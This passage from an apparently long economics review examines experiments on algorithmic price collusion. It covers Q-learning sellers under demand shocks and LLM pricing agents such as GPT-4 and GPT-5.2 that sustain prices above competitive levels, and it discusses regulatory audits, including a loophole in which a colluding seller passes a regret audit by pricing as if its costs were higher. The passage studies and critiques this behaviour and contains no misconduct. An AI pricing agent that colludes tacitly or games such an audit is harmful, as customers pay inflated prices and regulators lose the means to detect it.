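The same problem affects the paper's figures for customers. Consumer surplus (the value customers get beyond what they pay) was 20.6 percent lower under Q-learning than under competitive pricing when there were no shocks, and 62.1 percent higher in the harshest setting. Customers did better in that comparison only because better-informed competitors would have charged higher prices; the Q-learning sellers did not lower theirs. Sravon and colleagues conclude instead that shocks help customers mainly by disrupting coordination between algorithms.

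Small, slow shocks halved Δ, from 0.36 to 0.18, again mostly because the benchmark moved. The competitive price rose by 0.07 and the sellers' average price by only 0.01, so the margin between them narrowed from 0.16 to 0.10. Sravon and colleagues suggest that the algorithms coped better because these shocks changed gradually. But the Q-learning sellers' average price was almost identical in all four settings, and their Δ fell steadily as the shocks got larger, regardless of how persistent the shocks were. PSO's average price was 1.57 every time, yet its Δ ranged from 0.33 to −3.46.

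Sellers that charge 1.66 when the competitive price is 1.91 are not pricing above the competitive level, so in that sense the negative Δ is correct. It shows that the algorithms failed to exploit a change that would have let them charge more, not that they had been colluding and stopped.

### Why linear demand seemed to favour collusion

With linear demand, the harshest shocks raised Q-learning's Δ from 0.04 to 1.31, which is above the monopoly level. Prices again hardly changed, averaging 49 percent of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price without shocks and 53 percent with them. PSO reached a Δ of 1.11 while its average price was only 5 percent of the way up.

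Competitive and monopoly profits are very close in this market. Each seller earns 0.1959 at the competitive price of 0.43 and 0.2000 at the monopoly price of 0.50. A Δ of 1.31 therefore means that profit exceeds the competitive level by 0.0053, or less than 3 percent.

Sravon and colleagues argue that persistent shocks weaken competition by creating temporary differences in market share. A simpler possible explanation is that the simulation counts negative sales as zero. At the competitive price, a seller sells 0.457 units on average. If a shock is equally likely to add or remove 1 unit, sales are either 1.457 or −0.543, which still average 0.457. Counting the negative value as zero raises the average to 0.73, so the seller's profit increases even though its price hasn't changed.

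The paper doesn't test this explanation. The table shows a separate test, which uses the paper's demand formula, average prices and shock settings, and counts negative sales as zero. The third column divides the excess profit by 0.0041, the gap between the two benchmark profits, and the last column divides it by 0.05.

| Algorithm and shocks | Δ reported | Δ calculated, gap of 0.0041 | Δ calculated, gap of 0.05 |
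|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, none | 0.04 | 0.74 | 0.06 |
| Q-learning, large and brief | 0.74 | 9.6 | 0.78 |
| Q-learning, large and slow | 1.31 | 16.2 | 1.33 |
| PSO, none | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| PSO, large and brief | 0.60 | 7.6 | 0.62 |
| PSO, large and slow | 1.11 | 13.6 | 1.11 |

With the correct gap, the cut-off would raise Δ far more than the paper reports. With a gap of 0.05, the calculation comes close to all six figures, including the puzzlingly low 0.04 for Q-learning without shocks. It therefore seems likely that the simulation cut off sales at zero and that the researchers divided by too large a gap. This is only an inference, because the paper mentions neither, and its results for double DQN against DDPG without shocks fit the correct gap better.

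If sales do stop at zero, the competitive price should also have moved under linear demand. Sravon and colleagues recalculated it only for logit demand. For linear demand, they state that shocks leave the expected benchmarks unchanged, which is true only if sales can be negative. With sales cut off at zero, the competitive price in the harshest setting would be about 0.67, far above the 0.47 that Q-learning charged. The collapse under logit demand and the boom under linear demand could then be the same result, appearing different because the benchmark was adjusted only for logit demand.

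The Hotelling market looked stable by comparison. Q-learning's Δ was 0.44 without shocks and 0.49 with the harshest ones, and PSO's stayed at 0.24. Some of this stability is built into the model. Every customer buys from one seller or the other, so two sellers with equal prices each get half the market on average, regardless of the shocks.

The neural-network methods, however, raised their Hotelling prices. DDPG's prices rose from 52 to 70 percent of the way to the monopoly price, which is the paper's best evidence that shocks can push prices up. But market shares can't go below 0 or above 1, so large shocks probably raised the competitive price as well.

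### Which benchmark fits the firms

The competitive price depends on what sellers know. The benchmark of 1.91 assumes they know how likely each shock is but can't see the shocks. If competing sellers could see a shock of 0.69 in favour of one of them, that seller would charge about 1.82 and the other about 1.35. A price of 1.66 from the weaker seller would therefore be well above the competitive price if sellers can see the shock (about 1.35), but well below it if they can't (1.91).

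The algorithms in this experiment couldn't observe the shocks, so the uninformed benchmark is the better choice. But they also had to learn the odds from experience, and the training was far too short for that. Sravon and colleagues ran each market for 10,000 periods, which allowed an average of only three visits to each of the 3,375 cells in a Q-learning table. The algorithms in the 2020 experiment needed about 1.5 million periods to settle, and Frick's faster method needed about 50,000 with fixed demand.

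The Q-learning sellers were also still experimenting in the last 1,000 periods, which supplied the results. They charged a random price about 24 percent of the time. If the price list extends equally far beyond the competitive and monopoly prices, as it did in 2020, two sellers that always priced at random would average halfway between them. Q-learning averaged 48 percent of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price in the Hotelling market and 49 percent in the linear one, so those prices aren't good evidence that the algorithms had learned anything.

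Noisy demand also makes single runs unreliable. In *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, Wu and Zeevi (2026) point out that most theoretical work on algorithmic collusion ignores demand noise. In their model, sellers estimate a linear demand curve from noisy sales and vary their prices to learn more. The noise averages to zero, so it leaves the competitive price unchanged.

Wu and Zeevi show three runs of a market where two sellers ignore each other's prices when estimating demand. All three runs used the same settings, but prices ended up near the competitive level in one, near the collusive level in another and in between in the third. When sellers included rivals' prices in their estimates, prices converged to the competitive level. Because runs with the same settings can end at such different prices, an experiment with noisy demand needs many runs. Sravon and colleagues say only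 that they ran "multiple" ones.

### Deviation tests when demand moves

Sravon and colleagues planned to look for cycles of deviation and punishment as one sign of collusion, but they report no deviation test. They report prices alongside Δ, so readers can see the misleading movements in Δ. Neither measure can show whether punishment kept prices up.

A deviation test would need controls, especially in a market with shocks, because prices that recover after a disturbance are weak evidence of punishment. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso compared their trained Q-learning pairs with pairs whose tables held random numbers. After a forced price cut, the random pairs returned to their old prices 70 percent of the time, even though they had learned nothing. The trained pairs returned 99 percent of the time, in about 5 periods instead of 14.

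Another control paired each trained algorithm with a scripted rival that started at a high price and would switch permanently to the competitive price if undercut. Within four periods, 77 percent of the algorithms had undercut the rival, and they never regained the high price. Algorithms that had learned to avoid punishment should have undercut it less often.

A Q-learning algorithm whose table records only past prices responds the same way whether demand is strong or weak, so once learning stops, a hidden demand shock can't start a price war. To find out whether shocks break collusion, researchers would have to let the algorithms keep learning. They could then run each pair twice with the same sequence of shocks, forcing a price cut in only one run, so that any difference would come from the cut.

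This care would be needed because the effects can be tiny. When punishment didn't make undercutting unprofitable for Frick's algorithms, the gain from undercutting was typically a few hundredths of a percent. Random changes in demand would easily hide a gain that small in a simple before-and-after comparison.

### An audit that allows for changing demand

A regulator faces the same difficulty with real prices, which may change because demand changed or because a rival acted. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of hotels in a business district, whose prices rise and fall together without collusion because they all know that demand is higher during the week.

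Their audit measures regret, so it needs no competitive benchmark. For each price a seller used, it calculates how much more the seller would have earned by charging some other price every time instead. A hotel that charges $200 on weekdays and $120 at weekends has no regret if each price was the most profitable one for those days. Two colluding sellers do have regret. If both charge 1.70 in the standard logit market, either could have raised its profit per period from 0.304 to 0.321 by charging about 1.57, assuming its rival's prices stayed the same.

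The auditor doesn't need to know what demand information a seller had. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, explains that a seller reveals its information by changing its price, and the test checks whether the seller used that information well. The test uses data that the seller's algorithm records, including the probability it gave each price. Detecting half as much regret takes four times as much data.

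The audit tests whether a seller competes, so a seller could fail it without colluding, for example by overcharging because of a learning error. The Q-learning sellers that charged 1.66 when the competitive price was 1.91 might also fail, although their regret would come from charging too little.

Costs are a bigger problem, because the regulator often can't observe them. The audit therefore uses whichever cost makes the seller's regret smallest. In the standard market, when a rival charges 1.70, a seller with a cost of about 1.26 would also do best to charge 1.70. A colluding seller whose true cost is 1 could therefore pass by pricing as if its cost were 1.26. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) confirmed in experiments that a regulator who knows very little about a seller's costs may fail to detect high prices.

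Hartline and colleagues acknowledge this loophole and another, in which a seller ignores information that would have led it to charge less. Their model lets demand change every period but keeps each seller's cost fixed, so it would need an extension for markets such as petrol, where wholesale costs change daily.

### Questioning the algorithm directly

Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, argue that past prices can't show how an algorithm would have responded to situations that never arose. They propose that the auditor freeze the algorithms and find what each would charge in every possible situation, which gives a map of where prices would go next from each starting point.

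In a market with punishment, many routes back to the high price should pass through the same low-price situation. Eschenbaum and Meylahn measure this by finding the situation that lies on the most return routes. They tested the measure on 1,800 pairs of Q-learning algorithms, using a range of discount factors to get both competitive and collusive outcomes. The measure had a correlation of 0.67 with Δ. Among pairs with a discount factor of 0.95 and a Δ above 0.8, a single situation typically lay on the return routes from 223 of 224 others. The auditor can use the measure without knowing demand, costs or even which prices are high.

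If the algorithm takes demand as an input, an auditor could use the method to separate the two kinds of response, first changing the rival's last price while holding demand fixed, then changing demand while holding the rival's price fixed. But Eschenbaum and Meylahn tested their measure only with constant demand, and they call it a screen for further investigation, not proof of collusion. A bottleneck could also come from arbitrary entries for situations that rarely occurred in training.

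Changing markets also make the algorithm's responses harder to map. Four demand levels would raise the number of situations in the standard market from 225 to 900, and also remembering a second period of prices would raise it to more than 200,000. The algorithm may use data that the auditor can't obtain. If it keeps learning as demand changes, the frozen copy will go out of date, possibly before the auditor has finished testing it.

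## 2024 to 2026: pricing agents built on large language models

An LLM pricing agent is a large language model that takes a market's recent history and written instructions as input and outputs a price. Unlike a Q-learning program, it can work in a market it has never encountered without learning from scratch, because its developers have already trained it on an enormous body of text, including textbook accounts of competition. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reports that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu had recently adopted generative AI tools for pricing.

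These agents weaken the objection that algorithms learn too slowly to collude in a real market. They can reach high prices within a few hundred periods, while Q-learning needs hundreds of thousands or more. They may also recover faster from a lasting change. After a fall in demand, a Q-learning program has to correct its table one cell at a time. An LLM agent that reads the last 100 periods of data will see only data from the new market after 100 periods, or about four days if it reprices hourly. Until then, its history mixes data from before and after the change, and a weak model may draw the wrong conclusion. A firm can also tell the agent in plain words about a coming change, such as a tax that starts next Monday, before it shows up in the data.

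### Two prompts, two price levels

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer last revised their paper in August 2026 but ran the main experiment in late 2023 and early 2024. They put two GPT-4 agents in the standard two-seller market for 300 periods. Each agent received its unit cost, both sellers' prices for the last 100 periods, its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written in the previous period. It wasn't told the demand formula or that its competitor was a program, and the two could communicate only through their prices.

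The researchers compared two prompts, with 21 runs of each. Both contained an instruction to maximise long-run profit. The "profit prompt" also contained an instruction not to do anything to undermine profitability, while the "volume prompt" included a statement that charging less than a competitor usually sells more. Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level. Under the volume prompt, the average price was 1.69 and the profit gain Δ was about 0.55. Under the profit prompt, prices were higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and total profits came close to the monopoly level.

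About 220 of the more than 88,000 sentences in the agents' notes mentioned avoiding price wars. To find out whether the notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned to early periods of the finished runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then set prices 0.039 higher on average than in the original run. When the replacement sentence recommended undercutting, the agent set prices 0.038 lower. Both effects are small compared with the gap of 0.45 between the competitive and monopoly prices.

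The evidence that these agents punish price cuts is weaker. Under the profit prompt, when one seller cut its price by 0.10, the other typically cut its own by only about 0.01 in the next period. A seller that cared only about its current profit would cut by more, about 0.04 in response to a cut from 1.80 to 1.70. The researchers nevertheless call the observed response consistent with reward and punishment. A deviation test would give a clearer answer.

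In February 2026, the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the profit prompt, keeping demand and costs constant. Over 21 runs, the average price was 1.79 and Δ was about 0.43. If both sellers had charged 1.79 in every run, Δ would have been about 0.89, so prices must have varied a lot between runs or between the two sellers.

### A very small demand shock

Fish and colleagues tested random demand with GPT-4. As in the 2020 design, $a_0$, the appeal of buying neither product, changed at random each period. In this test, it could be −0.05, 0 or 0.05. They ran each prompt 21 times, for 300 periods per run, and added a warning to the prompts that the same price might earn different profits on different days. Prices stayed above the competitive level, and the profit prompt again led to higher prices than the volume prompt (p < 0.001).

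These shocks were too small to test collusion seriously. They changed the competitive and monopoly prices by at most 0.1 percent. If both sellers charge 1.70, each seller's profit stays between 0.296 and 0.312, and the worst shock lowers that profit about as much as a rival's price cut from 1.70 to 1.68 would. Shocks of this size had no visible effect on Q-learning in 2020 either, but larger ones did.

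The researchers also introduced the shocks and the warning together, so the design can't separate their effects. The warning alone could have affected prices, since one sentence in the prompt had already made a large difference to them in the main experiment. The researchers tested for a significant difference between the two prompts, but not between random and constant demand. On the latter, they report only that the agents behaved in a qualitatively similar way, which doesn't rule out a modest fall in prices.

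### Can the agents follow a drifting market?

*EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2025), a set of economic tests for language models, includes a pricing task with a more demanding kind of change. A single seller sets prices for one, four or ten products over 100 periods while customers' price sensitivity shifts. This sensitivity either keeps moving in one direction, by up to half its starting value, or rises and falls in regular waves. The seller has no competitor, so the task measures adaptation and not collusion. The score is the seller's profit over the last 50 periods as a percentage of the highest possible profit.

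The same researchers tested collusion separately, in the standard two-seller market with fixed demand. They ran each model 21 times for 300 periods, except GPT-4.1, which they ran 12 times. In the table's last column, 0 means the average price was at or below the competitive level and 1 means it was at or above the monopoly level. Each score in the other columns is an average over 12 markets.

| Model | Drifting demand, one product | Drifting demand, ten products | Two sellers, fixed demand |
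|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 96.8 | 71.9 | not tested |
| GPT-5 | 88.6 | 58.9 | 0.04 |
| o4-mini | 88.2 | 49.4 | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.5 | 62.8 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.6 | 66.8 | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83.3 | 58.7 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o | 76.1 | 46.7 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.8 | 39.1 | 0.46 |

With one product, Gemini 3 Pro Preview closely followed the best price as it moved in 10 of the 12 markets. GPT-5 scored 88.6 but adapted much less well. Profit changes little near the best price, so a model can score fairly high while tracking that price poorly. In its notes, GPT-5 mostly discussed small experiments around its current price, while Gemini 3 Pro Preview estimated how fast the market was drifting. Newer models generally did better, and scores on the ten-product task rose by about 18 points per year of release date.

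Models that coped better with drift tended to charge less in the two-seller test. Across the six models with results for both, the correlation between the one-product score and the collusion score is about −0.7. Six models are too few to establish a pattern, and GPT-5.2 doesn't fit it well, since its average price in the other experiment was about 70 percent of the way to the monopoly price. That experiment used a different set-up and let the model reason for longer. Skill at following a market could help an agent keep a collusive price up to date or find profitable price cuts. In *EconEvals*, Fish and colleagues never combined drift with competition, and they didn't include the model that tracked drift best in the two-seller test.

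### Two sellers and drifting demand

Tian (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, did combine them. Two GPT-5.2 agents competed for 30 periods while customers' price sensitivity gradually changed. Another language model then read the records and rewrote a page of advice that went into both agents' prompts. Tian repeated this for three rounds in four markets, then tested the advice in four new markets with different demand settings.

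Prices were already above the competitive level before any rewriting. The advice made them steadier but didn't significantly change total profit. The one significant result was that, after the third round, each seller's profit was closer to the monopoly level than at the start (p = 0.0303). Tian compared two measures with their starting values in each of three later rounds, for six comparisons in total. If these were independent and the advice did nothing, at least one p-value this low would occur about 17 percent of the time.

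Prices also stayed high and steady in the four new markets, though Tian reports no significance test for this. Q-learning programs, by contrast, did badly when they met an unfamiliar rival, but these agents didn't face one, because both sellers used the same model and the same advice. The model that wrote the advice also had access to both sellers' records, and its objective was to increase their combined profit. The experiment therefore resembles a software supplier coordinating two customers more than two firms acting independently.

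The drift is also gentler than it sounds. *EconEvals* and Tian both calculate profit as

$$\pi_i=q_i\left(\frac{p_i}{\alpha_i}-c_i\right)$$

where $q_i$ is a product's sales, $p_i$ its price, $c_i$ its cost and $\alpha_i$ the drifting parameter. Sales also depend on the price only through $p_i/\alpha_i$. If α rises by 20 percent for every product, sellers that raise their prices by 20 percent sell as much and earn as much as before. In the standard market, the competitive price would go from 1.47 to 1.77 and the monopoly price from 1.93 to 2.31, with no change in the profit from colluding or from undercutting. This is like inflation: the sellers have to update their price tags, but their reasons to collude or cheat stay the same.

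Tian's agents could calculate their own α from their price, sales, profit and cost, but they couldn't calculate their competitor's. If α fell for only one seller, that seller would have a reason to cut its price, and the other might mistake the cut for cheating. Tian doesn't report whether this happened, and the experiment had no comparison market without drift.

The rewritten advice told each agent to keep its price steady relative to its competitor's, instead of returning to a price that had worked before. This is sensible when price levels drift, but it might slow price cuts when both sellers' costs fall, because each would wait for the other to move.

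### Unequal information and more sellers

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* kept demand and costs fixed but varied the information available to the sellers. The main experiments used a version of the DeepSeek-R1 model, with ten runs per condition. When both agents could see each other's past prices, they charged 22 percent more than the competitive price on average. When only one could, they charged 7 percent more. In a typical run, the agent without the data kept its price at 1.60 and didn't follow its competitor's early attempt to charge more. The competitor eventually settled at 1.55.

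Demand shocks would probably make this harder for the agent with less data. With fixed demand, it can infer something about its competitor's price from its own sales. With random demand, low sales could also mean that fewer customers wanted the product, as in Green and Porter's model. The experiment didn't combine demand shocks with unequal data.

In a smaller check with GPT-5-mini, using five runs per condition, agents with equal data charged 57 percent more than the competitive price, and agents with unequal data charged 42 percent more. The researchers count this as the same pattern, but price increases can be misleading. A 57 percent increase puts the price at 2.31, far above the monopoly price. If both sellers charged the average price in each case, Δ would be about 0.14 with equal data and 0.83 with unequal data, so unequal data probably made the sellers much better off even though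 it lowered the price.

The experiment also compared markets with two to five sellers. Its results table compares every price with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, although the competitive price falls as sellers are added. The last two columns below use the standard demand formula to correct for this.

| Sellers | Average price | Reported excess over 1.47 | Competitive price for that many sellers | Corrected excess |
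|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 22% | 1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 36% | 1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 11% | 1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 3% | 1.31 | 15% |

With three sellers, prices were exactly the monopoly price for a market of that size. With four, they were about as far above the competitive price as with two. Prices with five sellers never settled, and 1.51 is the average of the lowest price in the final period, so prices were probably more than 15 percent above the competitive price. The number of sellers in each market never changed, so these results don't show what would happen if a new seller entered a market where prices were already high.

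In another condition, an LLM agent faced a Q-learning program that had already trained against a copy of itself. Prices ended 2 percent above the competitive level if the program had stopped learning and 8 percent above if it was still learning. None of the 20 runs settled within 1,000 periods, because the LLM agent tried to hold a steady price while the program kept jumping between prices. One fast-adapting seller was not enough for lasting collusion, so the learning-speed objection may still apply where some competitors use older software.

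### Prices that stop moving

Models differ so much that a finding about one may not apply to another. *Who Leads and Who Collects* tested the cheapest models from four companies in a market with four sellers and no shocks, with 20 runs of 200 periods for each combination. When all the sellers used the same model, Δ averaged 0.79 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.72 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 0.24 for DeepSeek Flash and −0.15 for GPT-5 nano. The GPT sellers' average price was 2.62, well above the monopoly price of 2.05, and it never settled, so their negative Δ was not a result of competition.

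Gemini and Claude sellers almost stopped changing their prices early on. After period 30, Gemini changed its price in 8 percent of periods and Claude in 3 percent. When a rival newly undercut them, they lowered their own price in the next period only about a fifth of the time. Because they punished undercutting so weakly, their high prices may not have been collusive in the strict sense. This also suggests that a new seller could undercut them for some time with little response.

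Prices this rigid could hurt customers if costs fell. With four competing sellers, a lasting fall in unit cost from 1.0 to 0.8 would lower the price by about 0.20. Sellers that had stopped adjusting their prices might not pass on any of the saving, though they would also be slow to pass on a rise in costs. But the agents may have stopped adjusting only because the market was not changing, in which case a cost shock might start them experimenting again.

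Starting prices also seem to influence where these markets settle. Every Gemini seller began at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50, in every run. In 4 of the 20 all-Gemini runs, prices stayed at 3.00, where each seller earned less than half the competitive profit. Results from new markets with different costs or demand can't show how established sellers would respond to a shock in the middle of a run, when they already have prices, notes and a history to build on.

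How a firm uses a model can matter as much as which model it chooses. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied sellers of identical products. Agents that set a new price every period, using full price histories, could keep prices high when they faced one another. In a cheaper arrangement, the model received only a summary of past results and chose a probability for each possible price every 25 periods. Two agents of this kind moved towards the competitive price. The arrangements differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show that less frequent decisions alone lowered prices. The cheaper agent could also take up to 25 periods to respond to a shock.

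### Testing a change in mid-run

The experiments in Fish et al., Tian, *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* and *Who Leads and Who Collects* exposed competing LLM agents to only two kinds of change within a run, tiny independent demand shocks and a gradual drift in price sensitivity. None included large or persistent demand shocks, booms that sellers can see before they set prices, cost changes, or sellers entering or leaving the market. They also omitted a sudden, lasting fall in demand, which would be the most direct test of whether these agents adapt better than Q-learning programs.

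A cost shock would be easy to add. Researchers could let two agents compete for 150 periods, raise both sellers' costs from 1.0 to 1.2, and continue for another 150. A perfect cartel would pass on much less of the increase than competing sellers would. One group of agents would receive a written warning about the change and a second wouldn't, to separate the effect of the warning from that of the shock. A third group would face no change, because some models' prices drift even in a stable market. With 20 runs per group, the test would need 36,000 pricing decisions, about a fifth of the number in *Who Leads and Who Collects*.
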